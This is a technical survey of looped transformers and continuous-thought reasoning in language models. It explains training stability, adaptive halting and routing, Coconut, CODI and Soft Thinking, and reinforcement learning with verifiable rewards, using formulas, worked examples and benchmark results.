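The first two attempts to train Huginn at full size failed. In the first, every loop made the hidden states of different tokens more alike, until the model had practically the same vector at every position. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded after Geiping and colleagues changed how the layers normalise their vectors (rescale them to a standard size) and lowered the learning rate, which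 sets how much the weights change at each training step. Neither problem had appeared in their small test models.

States can also grow out of control. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain this by writing one loop as a sum of three parts:

$$h_{t+1} = \bar{A}\,h_t + \bar{B}\,e + \bar{\mathcal{R}}(h_t, e)$$

The first part carries the old state forward, the second adds the input, and the third contains everything the transformer layers do. Prairie and colleagues drop the third part and study the other two. Suppose $\bar{A}$ is a single number, the state starts at zero, and the input adds 1 at every loop. If $\bar{A}$ is 0.9, the state reaches 9.7 after 32 loops and never exceeds 10. If $\bar{A}$ is 1.1, the state reaches 201 after 32 loops and keeps growing by about 10% per loop.

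In a real model $\bar{A}$ is a matrix, and its spectral radius has to stay below 1. The spectral radius describes how strongly repeated multiplication by the matrix stretches a vector in the long run. Adding the input directly to the state fixes the spectral radius at exactly 1, and Huginn's learned matrix allows it to exceed 1. The training runs that broke down had learned values of 1 or more, while the successful runs had stayed below 1.

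Prairie and colleagues' model, Parcae, makes such values impossible. Its $\bar{A}$ has entries only on the diagonal, each of the form $\exp(-\Delta e^{a})$, where $\Delta$ is a positive step size and $a$ is a learned number, so each of these entries lies between 0 and 1 whatever the model learns. In their tests, a Huginn-style model without extra normalisation trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, whereas Parcae did so at all five. With 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 28.4 on a collection of language benchmarks, compared with 25.5 for an ordinary transformer with as many parameters and the same data, but Parcae used more computation. The mathematical guarantee covers only the simplified system, because the transformer layers left out of the analysis can also enlarge the state.

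In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran it for more loops. When the layer normalised its vectors before each update, the updates accumulated and the state drifted until accuracy collapsed. When it normalised them after each update, the state stayed bounded but settled on values that gave wrong answers. Adding a prelude and a coda hardly changed these results, but training with random loop counts reduced the drift considerably.

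A training method called STARS addresses this by training the model towards a stable fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged and that nearby states move towards. The square root calculation has one at 4.472. The stability of a fixed point depends on how much one loop enlarges or shrinks a small disturbance. STARS estimates this factor and penalises the model when the estimate is too high.

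*DeepLoop* addresses a different cause, which is that a training change to a shared layer's weights takes effect at every loop, and the effects can add up. DeepLoop therefore sets the balance between a layer's input and its update according to the total depth, counting every loop. This improved results in looped models the size of GPT-2 small and medium and made no difference in models that didn't loop.

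### Running more loops than in training

Huginn can run for more loops than it usually did in training. A version with averaged weights solved 47.2% of GSM8K problems when run for 64 loops, which is twice the training average. However, training occasionally used that many loops, since by the formula above about one draw in twenty would be 64 or higher. The converted TinyLlama is a stricter test because it still worked well at eight times its training average.

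Ouro can lose accuracy when it runs for too many loops. Yang and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which spent most of its training at exactly four loops, and found that its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen 20.5% below its peak by the eighth loop. With STARS, the peak was about 4% higher, but accuracy still fell 8.3% from that peak.

Being able to run more loops does not mean gaining much from them. Prairie and colleagues trained models with averages of between 2 and 12 loops, tested them with up to 24, and found that the error follows

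$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

where $T$ is the number of loops and $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ a floor that more loops cannot lower. The models came close to this floor at about their training average. Earlier researchers had seen looped networks solve harder problems than those in training by running longer, but mostly on small artificial tasks. McLeish and colleagues list achieving the same in language models as an unsolved problem.

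## Deciding how many loops each token gets

Most of the looped models described so far run every token through the same number of loops. This wastes computation if some tokens are easier to predict than others. In the cafeteria problem, a model probably needs little computation to predict that "How many" continues with "apples", and more to predict the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to let the model set the number of loops for each token, an idea that predates the transformer.

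### Adding up halting probabilities

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed the method for networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. Such a network normally updates its state once per item. Graves let it repeat the update and added a "halting unit", which turns the state after each step $i$ into a number $h_i$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at step $N$, when these numbers first add up to at least $1 - \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.01$:

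$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} h_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} h_i\, y_i + R\, y_N$$

The final output $y$ is a weighted average of the outputs $y_i$ at each step. The last step gets the remaining weight, $R$, so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose an easy token has halting values of 0.7 and 0.4. Their sum passes 0.99 at the second step, so the network stops there and gives the two outputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A hard token with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 runs for four steps, and its outputs get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

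Without a penalty, the network would tend to continue for as long as possible. Graves therefore added a penalty of $\tau(N + R)$ to the training error, which is $2.3\tau$ for the easy token and $4.4\tau$ for the hard one. $N$ changes only in whole steps and provides no gradient, so training reduces $R$ by raising the earlier halting values. Once the first three values for the hard token add up to 0.99, the network stops after three steps. The result depends heavily on $\tau$, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it.

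Graves found that networks could still run for many steps under a seemingly simpler penalty on the expected number of steps. They learned to put nearly all the weight on the first step, continue with halting values of zero, and then produce a final output so large that it dominated the average despite its small weight.

Graves tested the method by having networks decide whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd number of ones. Networks without extra steps were wrong almost 40% of the time, while those with a small enough penalty had an average error rate below 5%. On Wikipedia text the gains were small, but the networks took more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at spaces between words.

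*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the same rule separately to each position in a looped transformer. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged so that positions still running can attend to it. On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, positions ran for an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. Halting lowered the average error from 0.47% to 0.29% for models trained on all 20 bAbI tasks together, but slightly worsened machine translation.

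### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers up to four times, has a similar gate. After each loop $t$, the gate estimates $\lambda_t$, the probability of stopping now if the token has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop $t$ is then

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the first three values of $\lambda$ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the four loops have probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The token stops when the running total reaches a threshold set by whoever runs the model. A threshold of 0.5 would stop this token after two loops, and 0.8 would stop it after three. Ouro then uses the prediction from that loop alone, without averaging.

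During training, Zhu, Wang and colleagues weight the prediction error $\ell_t$ at each loop by $p_t$. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal, improve further and attract still more probability, until the gate always chooses the last loop. An extra term counteracts this by rewarding entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

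$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is zero if one loop has all the probability and reaches its maximum of about 1.39 if each of the four has 25%.

In a second stage, Zhu, Wang and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate, based on how much the latest loop reduced the error. The target probability of continuing is $\sigma(50(I - 0.005))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $I$ is the reduction in error, counted as zero if the error grew. A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, but the target never falls below 0.44, its value when the loop brings no improvement, so the gate is never trained to stop with high probability.

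On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the smaller Ouro scored about 64% with the original gate at an average of 2.5 loops, and 66% after the second stage. It scored 60.4% with every question fixed at two loops and 66.7% at three, so running a random half of the questions for two loops and the rest for three would give about 63.6%. By this comparison, the original gate added very little and the second stage added about two points. A rule that stops when the hidden state hardly changes came within one or two points of the gate after the second stage.

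### Mixture-of-Recursions

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a router to decide how many times each token goes through a shared block of layers. The router is a small learned component that scores tokens. They trained it together with the rest of the model and tried two ways of using it.

In expert-choice routing, each loop selects its tokens. With 12 tokens and a maximum of three loops, for example, the first loop processes all 12, the second takes the 8 with the highest scores, and the third takes 4 of those 8. A token that drops out cannot return. The total amount of computation is predictable, but an easy text gets as much as a hard one.

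In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token a depth before the first loop, so the total number of loops can vary from text to text. But the router may send too many tokens to the same depth, so training needs an extra term to balance the assignments. With up to three loops and equal training compute, token-choice routing averaged 40.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for expert-choice routing. The lower score may be because the router has to estimate how hard a token is before any loop has run.

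The expert-choice models compared well with an ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation:

| Model | Distinct parameters | Training tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 42.3 |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 42.6 |
| Up to two loops | 167 million | 27 billion | 43.1 |
| Up to three loops | 118 million | 30 billion | 42.6 |
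| Up to four loops | 98 million | 30 billion | 41.6 |

Part of the advantage comes from the extra training text, which the adaptive models could process because they skipped some loops. When the model with up to two loops trained on only 20 billion tokens, it scored 42.9% and used 25% less computation than the ordinary transformer.

Bae and colleagues also compared models at four sizes, measured by the ordinary transformer's parameter count. At 135 million parameters, the ordinary transformer predicted text better, probably because Mixture-of-Recursions had only about a third as many distinct weights. At 360 million, 730 million and 1.7 billion, Mixture-of-Recursions matched or often beat it, especially with small and medium training budgets. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, notes that several results are very close at the largest budget. Even that budget was tiny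 by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about large models.

### Problems with stopping early

Suppose the token "23" stops after two loops, and a later token continues to a third. There, the later token needs to attend to the third-loop keys and values of "23", which the model never computed. *River-LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary transformers that skip their upper layers. The usual remedies are to compute the missing keys and values later, hide the token from the deeper layers, or prevent later tokens from going deeper than earlier ones, but each gives up some of the benefit of stopping early.

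Mixture-of-Recursions can restrict attention in each loop to tokens that also reached that loop, or reuse the first loop's keys and values in all later loops. Reuse saves more memory, but it lowered the three-loop model's average score from 42.6% to 41.9%. It does much more harm in a model that was not trained with it. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues kept only the first loop's keys and values while Ouro generated text, its GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 18.7%.

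The Ouro code released on Hugging Face avoids the gap by running every loop for every token before choosing an output. The gate therefore affects which prediction the model uses but saves no computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B has no gate, so its loop count is fixed.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres et al., 2026) introduces Ragged KV, a simple way to let Ouro stop looping early. A token that stops early has no keys and values for the loops it skipped, so later tokens use those from the last loop it completed. Without further training, this reduced computation and cache memory by up to 30% while keeping roughly the accuracy of four loops.

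Running fewer loops on a token can reduce accuracy even when no cache entries are missing. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Huginn had complete 32-loop keys and values for all earlier tokens, but accuracy collapsed when the current token ran for only the first few loops.

Varying the number of loops also makes batching harder. Servers process tokens from many users in one batch, but a token that needs two loops cannot share a standard forward pass with one that needs four. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) addresses this by forming new batches between loops and predicting which tokens are about to stop. The method works best for models that loop the whole stack, such as Ouro, because large parts outside the loop, such as Huginn's prelude and coda, complicate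 the scheduling.

Variable depth also interfered with Ouro's reinforcement learning, because the software that quickly generates sample answers assumes a fixed number of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried generating answers with all four loops and then training as if each token had stopped early, but performance didn't improve. Using four loops for both generation and training removed this mismatch, but didn't improve performance either.

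Expert-choice routing also leaks information about later tokens. During training, whether the fifth token gets another loop can depend on the score of the ninth, but when the model generates text, the ninth token does not exist yet. Bae and colleagues added a training term that pushes the scores of selected tokens towards 1 and those of the others towards 0, so that the model can select each token using only that token's score. In one of their models, the added term separated the two groups perfectly.

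### Which tokens get the extra loops

Bae and colleagues conclude from a sample passage that Mixture-of-Recursions gives more loops to tokens that matter more for meaning. "People" and "Drugs" went through three loops. But the pattern is not very consistent, since "and" went through two loops while words of moderate importance typically went through only one.

Ouro's gate varies the number of loops between tokens less than its design suggests. Mishra and colleagues found that almost all tokens stopped after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and almost none stopped after one. Most stopped at the same depth as the token before them.

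They blame the entropy term, which applies to each token separately. If four tokens of increasing difficulty stop with certainty after one, two, three and four loops, each has an entropy of zero, so the term gives this sensible arrangement the worst possible score. Mishra and colleagues instead apply the term to the average over all tokens in a training batch. In this example, the average probability of stopping is 25% at each loop, which is perfectly even.

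Mishra and colleagues tested the change by training small models with 160 million parameters. With the original term, tokens again stopped at similar depths. With the new one, depths varied much more, and in a few samples the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. They then made further changes to train the model to stop early with Ragged KV. The resulting model predicted text better when tokens stopped at their chosen depth than when all of them ran for four loops. They lacked the resources to test this at the scale of Ouro.

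Even Ouro's limited variation in loop count appears useful. With Ragged KV and a low threshold, the larger Ouro reasoning model averaged 2.3 loops per token and solved 58.5% of problems on six difficult benchmarks. It solved 48.9% with exactly two loops and 61.8% with three, and linear interpolation between those results gives about 53% at 2.3 loops. This suggests that the extra loops went to tokens that benefited from them, although a control with randomly assigned loops would be stronger evidence.

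A model may not need a learned gate to find these tokens. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. Some models had a gate, while others had none and learned to make predictions at every loop, with fixed weights on the errors. Stopping the gateless models once their predictions were confident enough often worked at least as well as using a learned gate. Popescu and colleagues also froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The results suggested that the main problem was that training a gate and a model together made the model's intermediate states less useful, rather than that the gates were too simple. In the released Ouro models, the learned gates were competitive with simple rules but not always better.

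*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares an untrained stopping rule with a trained router on a frozen looped model. The rule stops a token when another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities. The router is trained on examples to predict whether the model's top prediction will still change. At both model sizes tested, the router had no advantage over the rule.

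But a prediction that has stopped changing can still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using the correct next token, which is known during training, to choose the depth. Each token would train at the first loop that predicts it correctly, or at the last loop if none does.

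## Continuous thoughts: feeding a vector back instead of a token

Continuous-thought models add positions to the sequence, as a written chain-of-thought does, whereas looped transformers add computation at each position. Most later work on continuous thoughts builds on Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024.

### How Coconut works

In latent mode, Coconut uses its last hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a token. This is possible because a hidden state has the same number of dimensions as a token's embedding.

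Two special tokens mark the start and end of latent mode. If $Q$ is the question and $h$ is the last hidden state at the latest position, the continuous thoughts are

$$z_1 = h(Q, \text{start}), \qquad z_{m+1} = h(Q, \text{start}, z_1, \ldots, z_m)$$

The start marker comes right after the question. After the end marker, the model writes ordinary tokens again. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they mostly used that.

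### Replacing written steps stage by stage

No dataset shows what a good continuous thought looks like. Hao and colleagues therefore start with written solutions and remove the steps gradually, a curriculum they adapted from an earlier method called iCoT. One GSM8K problem asks how much a man pays per year to have his grass cut. It grows half an inch a month, he has it cut from 4 inches to 2, and each cut costs $100. With two thoughts for each removed step, training on this problem goes as follows:

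| Stage | What comes after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, 100 × 3 = 300, answer |
| Final | 6 thoughts, answer |

At stage $k$, with $c$ thoughts per removed step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid Q, z_1, \ldots, z_{kc}, y_{<t}\right)$$

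where $y$ is the remaining written text, including the answer. The question and the thoughts do not count towards the loss. At stage 1, for example, nothing rewards the two thoughts for resembling "4 − 2 = 2". Training changes them only in ways that make the remaining equations and the answer more probable. It can do so because the model never samples a token in latent mode, so gradients pass from each thought back to the one before.

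On GSM8K, accuracy rose as $c$, the number of continuous thoughts per step, increased from 0 to 2. At $c = 3$, accuracy fell slightly, and the training error spiked when training removed the last written steps.

### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. For GSM8K, they trained it on about 386,000 synthetic problems. They also used two logic datasets about invented categories. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules. In ProsQA, which they created, the model must use rules such as "every shumpus is a rempus" to decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. An average ProsQA problem has 23 names and categories with 36 links between them, and its shortest solution takes about four steps.

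The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Each continuous thought counts as a token.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Direct answer | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's curriculum, but no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
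| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |

Written reasoning was clearly more accurate than Coconut on GSM8K, but it took 0.26 seconds per problem, compared with 0.09 for Coconut. On ProsQA, Coconut was more accurate by almost 20 points. The model that wrote out its steps often took a wrong branch early, then produced a nonexistent rule or ended at the wrong category.

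The fourth row complicates this result. A model that went through the same curriculum but had no continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of Coconut's advantage there seems to come from the gradual removal of written steps. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be what limits models on the two logic datasets. On GSM8K, the thoughts themselves added 12.5 points. (Gains over direct answers were smaller when they tried larger Llama models.)

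### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues think Coconut does well on ProsQA because a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. When they made the model switch to text after one thought on one problem, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. This resembles a breadth-first search, which follows all branches one step at a time. But an ordinary model also spreads its probability over several tokens before it picks one, so the pattern is weak evidence of parallel search. Later researchers have tested the idea more directly with probes and interventions.

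For example, suppose the rules are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the question is whether A leads to E or to G. A model that writes its steps has to choose B or C first. If it chooses B, it reaches D, a dead end, and has to go back.

Now give each point an embedding $u$ of length 1, with all the embeddings at right angles, so that the dot product of any two different ones is zero. A continuous thought can then be the scaled sum of every point reached so far:

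$$z_0 = u_A, \qquad z_1 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E}{\sqrt{5}}$$

To answer, the model compares $z_2$ with the two candidates. The dot product is about 0.45 for E and 0 for G, so it answers E without having chosen between B and C.

Two layers are enough to get from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The first copies the start and end of each rule to a single position. The second uses attention to compare $z_1$ with the start of each rule. Rules that start at A, B or C match, with a dot product of 0.58, while F→G scores zero. Attention therefore adds mainly B, C, D and E, the ends of the matching rules. The feed-forward part then removes points with very little weight and gives the rest equal weight.

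*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this construction works with one fixed set of weights for every directed graph up to a chosen size, if the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the most steps needed to get from any point to another reachable point). The proof assumes that each point has its own token, that the embeddings are at right angles to each other (so the vectors need more dimensions as the vocabulary grows), that the input has a maximum length, and that exactly one of the two candidates is reachable.

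The shortest known written reasoning method for a transformer of fixed depth takes on the order of $n^2$ steps on a graph with $n$ vertices. This doesn't prove that continuous thoughts are more powerful, because someone might still find a shorter one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave the question to future work.

They also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. With written steps, it scored about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote its steps scored 83%. Guessing would score 50%. The main comparison leaves out a model trained with the curriculum but without thoughts, which had nearly matched Coconut in the original tests.

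The trained model's attention partly follows the construction. At the first step, the model gave an average attention score of 2.12 to rules starting from a reachable point and 0.04 to the others. By the fourth step, these scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while rules on the correct route received 2.23. The model apparently searches broadly at first and then focuses on the correct route.

Surprisingly, the model learns to search broadly even though its training examples show only one correct route. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how strongly a thought attends to matching rules. If this attention is too weak, the model treats all rules alike, and if it is too strong, points with several incoming rules dominate the rest. The paper proves that under Coconut's training this strength first grows and then levels off, which leaves several points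 with comparable weights. The proof covers a simplified second layer and assumes that the first layer already copies the rules correctly.

### CODI: learning from written reasoning in one stage

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the curriculum with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under easier conditions. The same model trains simultaneously as a "teacher", which learns to write out the steps and the answer, and as a "student", which produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Each thought goes through a small additional network before it becomes the next input.

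Both versions reach the words "The answer is:" just before answering. The teacher's hidden state at the colon reflects the written steps, so CODI trains the student to match it:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\,\text{sg}[t_l] - s_l\right|$$

$T$ and $S$ are the prediction errors of the teacher and the student, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. The matching term $D$ averages the difference between the teacher's state $t_l$ and the student's state $s_l$ over all $M$ layers, and sg ("stop gradient") means this term adjusts only the student's state. Shen and colleagues remove the last step from the teacher's solutions because otherwise the teacher can copy the answer from it. When they left that step in, the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the matching term, it fell to 24.5%.

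CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching the 44.1% that GPT-2 achieved with written steps, and was 2.7 times faster. Coconut scored 34.1% with the same base model and, like CODI, six thoughts. With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning.

These written solutions contain only equations, which makes them unusually short. When Shen and colleagues trained on solutions with full sentences, GPT-2 scored 35.3% with CODI and 34.8% with written steps, and CODI was 5.9 times faster. They studied only mathematics problems, mostly at grade-school level.

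### Soft Thinking and SoftCoT

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, avoid training altogether. At each reasoning step, their method feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

$$\tilde{e}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k} p[k]\, e(k)$$

Suppose a model is multiplying 43 by 34 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4 as the next token. The next input is then the weighted sum of their embeddings, $0.6\,e(\text{4}) + 0.4\,e(\text{30})$. Zhang and colleagues mix only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens. The model writes its final answer in ordinary tokens.

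Feeding back a hidden state doesn't work without training, at least in large models. Small models often use the same matrix for embeddings and for scoring the next token, which helps align hidden states with embeddings. Models above about 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices. Zhang and colleagues fed hidden states directly back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It solved no problems from AIME 2024 or the programming test LiveCodeBench, and always ran to the 32,768-token limit.

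A mix of embeddings is closer to the inputs the model was trained on, but the model can still start repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues added a rule, Cold Stop, that ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of consecutive steps. With this rule, QwQ-32B averaged 86.3% on four mathematics and science tests, against 83.8% with written reasoning, and its correct solutions were 11.6% shorter.

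Much of this gain depends on Cold Stop. Without it, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, below the 76.9% it scored with written chain-of-thought. Zhang and colleagues also report results for the best of several stopping thresholds, which favours their method.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results with the same software. On eight benchmarks, plain Soft Thinking averaged 80.1% with QwQ-32B, compared with 82.4% for ordinary sampling. With a DeepSeek model of the same size, Soft Thinking averaged 72.1% and ordinary sampling 78.5%.

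They also tested whether a mixed input makes a model follow several paths. They gave QwQ-32B the full mix, then only its most probable token, then only the second most probable. The predictions after the mix were nearly identical to those after the top token alone. In another test, they mixed two tokens with different meanings, weighted 60% and 40%. Words related to both appeared in the first two or three layers, but those related to the second token then faded. Plain Soft Thinking therefore behaves much like always picking the most probable token. Adding random noise to the mixing weights gave better results than both plain Soft Thinking and written reasoning. These findings don't rule out parallel search in Coconut, which trains the model to use its continuous inputs.

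*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small helper model that reads the problem and produces a few vectors. A trained layer converts these vectors into a form the main model can use. The main model receives them along with the problem, then writes its reasoning as usual. SoftCoT therefore supplements the written chain-of-thought that Coconut and CODI replace.

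### Exploring and calculating

Coconut's results suggest that continuous thoughts may help with searching but hurt exact calculation. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that this trade-off comes from how certain the model is at each step. They measure certainty with a "Symbolic Index", the probability of the most likely token:

$$\mathcal{I}_S = \max_u p(u \mid h, x)$$

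A high index protects against small amounts of noise because it guarantees a wide gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. The gap is at least $\log\frac{\mathcal{I}_S}{1-\mathcal{I}_S}$, which is 4.6 for an index of 0.99 but only 0.4 for an index of 0.6. At 0.6, far less noise can change which token comes first. Writing the top token also removes any noise too small to change which token that is.

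Continuous thoughts have no such rounding. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $L$ and adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the vector's $d$ numbers. After $M$ steps, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

After six steps, this is 2.6 times the error of a single step if $L = 0.8$, and 18 times if $L = 1.2$. In arithmetic, even a small error can turn one number into another. The formula assumes that each state depends only on the previous one, but Coconut's thoughts can also attend to the original question, so the model can read the numbers there without accumulated error.

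Certainty has a cost when several options deserve consideration. With $B$ options, the model's probabilities $p$ differ from an even spread $q$ by at least

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \ge \log B + \mathcal{I}_S \log \mathcal{I}_S + (1-\mathcal{I}_S)\log\frac{1-\mathcal{I}_S}{B-1}$$

For four options, this minimum is 0 at an index of 0.25, 0.27 at 0.6 and 1.32 at 0.99. (Zou and colleagues put $p$ and $q$ in the opposite order, for which the bound can fail, for example with ten options and an index of 0.8.)

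In their experiments with GPT-2, the index during latent steps was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA. When they added noise, the accuracy of written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped, while that of latent reasoning fell immediately, especially on GSM8K. These results fit the theory, but a low index doesn't necessarily mean that the model is weighing options. Coconut's thoughts are never trained to predict tokens, so the probabilities calculated from them may be spread out for that reason alone.

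The evidence for a fundamental trade-off is weaker than the evidence for noise sensitivity. Zou and colleagues take their accuracy figures from the Coconut paper, where a model without any thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA. CODI also nearly closed the gap on GSM8K with the same base model, which suggests that Coconut's weakness in arithmetic came largely from its training.

Zou and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. A model trained only on questions and answers can reduce its error by learning shortcuts from question to answer, so its thoughts never come to carry any reasoning. The curriculum prevents this because early thoughts have to support the written steps that follow them. Coconut's results without the curriculum are consistent with this. Their proof adds little because it assumes that the curriculum supplies ideal thoughts and that the model's own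 thoughts are worse by a fixed amount. CODI works without stages, so a curriculum isn't strictly necessary, but it also learns from written solutions, which these small models so far seem to need. Whether rewards could replace written solutions is a question for reinforcement learning research.

### Why each thought must wait for the last

When a model trains on a written solution, it can process 1,000 tokens in a single forward pass because the text already provides the input at every position. With continuous thoughts, the model computes each thought from the previous one, so it has to finish one pass before it can start the next.

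Training with $n$ thoughts therefore takes $n + 1$ forward passes in a row, one for each thought and one for the text that follows. A KV cache avoids repeating earlier calculations, so the total amount of arithmetic doesn't have to grow much. Training still takes longer, because training chips are most efficient when they process many positions at once, and most of these passes add only one position per problem. Backpropagation then has to go through the same passes in reverse order.

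Training with six continuous thoughts, as on GSM8K, takes seven passes per example, which is manageable for a small model. Longer reasoning would need far more passes. QwQ-32B's correct written solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 12,000 tokens. If each continuous thought replaced ten tokens, a training example of that length would need about 1,200 passes in a row.

CODI has the same problem, since it also generates its thoughts one by one during training. Training GPT-2 took about 36 hours on one A100 GPU, and Llama-3.2-1B took about 48. Shen and colleagues warn that the first of six thoughts receives its training signal only from the end of the chain, at least six steps later, which could make longer chains harder to learn.

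Looped models largely avoid this problem. Each loop can process every position in a training text at once, so four loops take four passes through the shared layers whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. This may help explain why Ouro could be trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, while Coconut and CODI adapt existing models using fewer than 400,000 problems. Hao and colleagues think consistently beating written reasoning will probably require pre-training in latent space, and they leave more efficient training as an open problem.

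## Reinforcement learning on latent states

Coconut and CODI learn their continuous thoughts from written solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only problems with answers that a program can check, and developers already use it to train models to write long chains-of-thought. It is harder to apply to continuous thoughts, which are vectors, because the usual algorithms adjust the probabilities of sampled tokens.

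### How reward trains written reasoning

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic setup, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A scoring function gives a positive reward if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution $i$ gets an "advantage" that compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

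$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the cafeteria problem and only one arrives at 9. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, training then follows the gradient

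$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of solution $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave that token. This pushes up the probability of every token in the correct solution and pushes down those in the wrong ones. A pointless remark in the correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive subtraction, but over many problems such remarks also turn up in wrong solutions, so the effects tend to cancel out.

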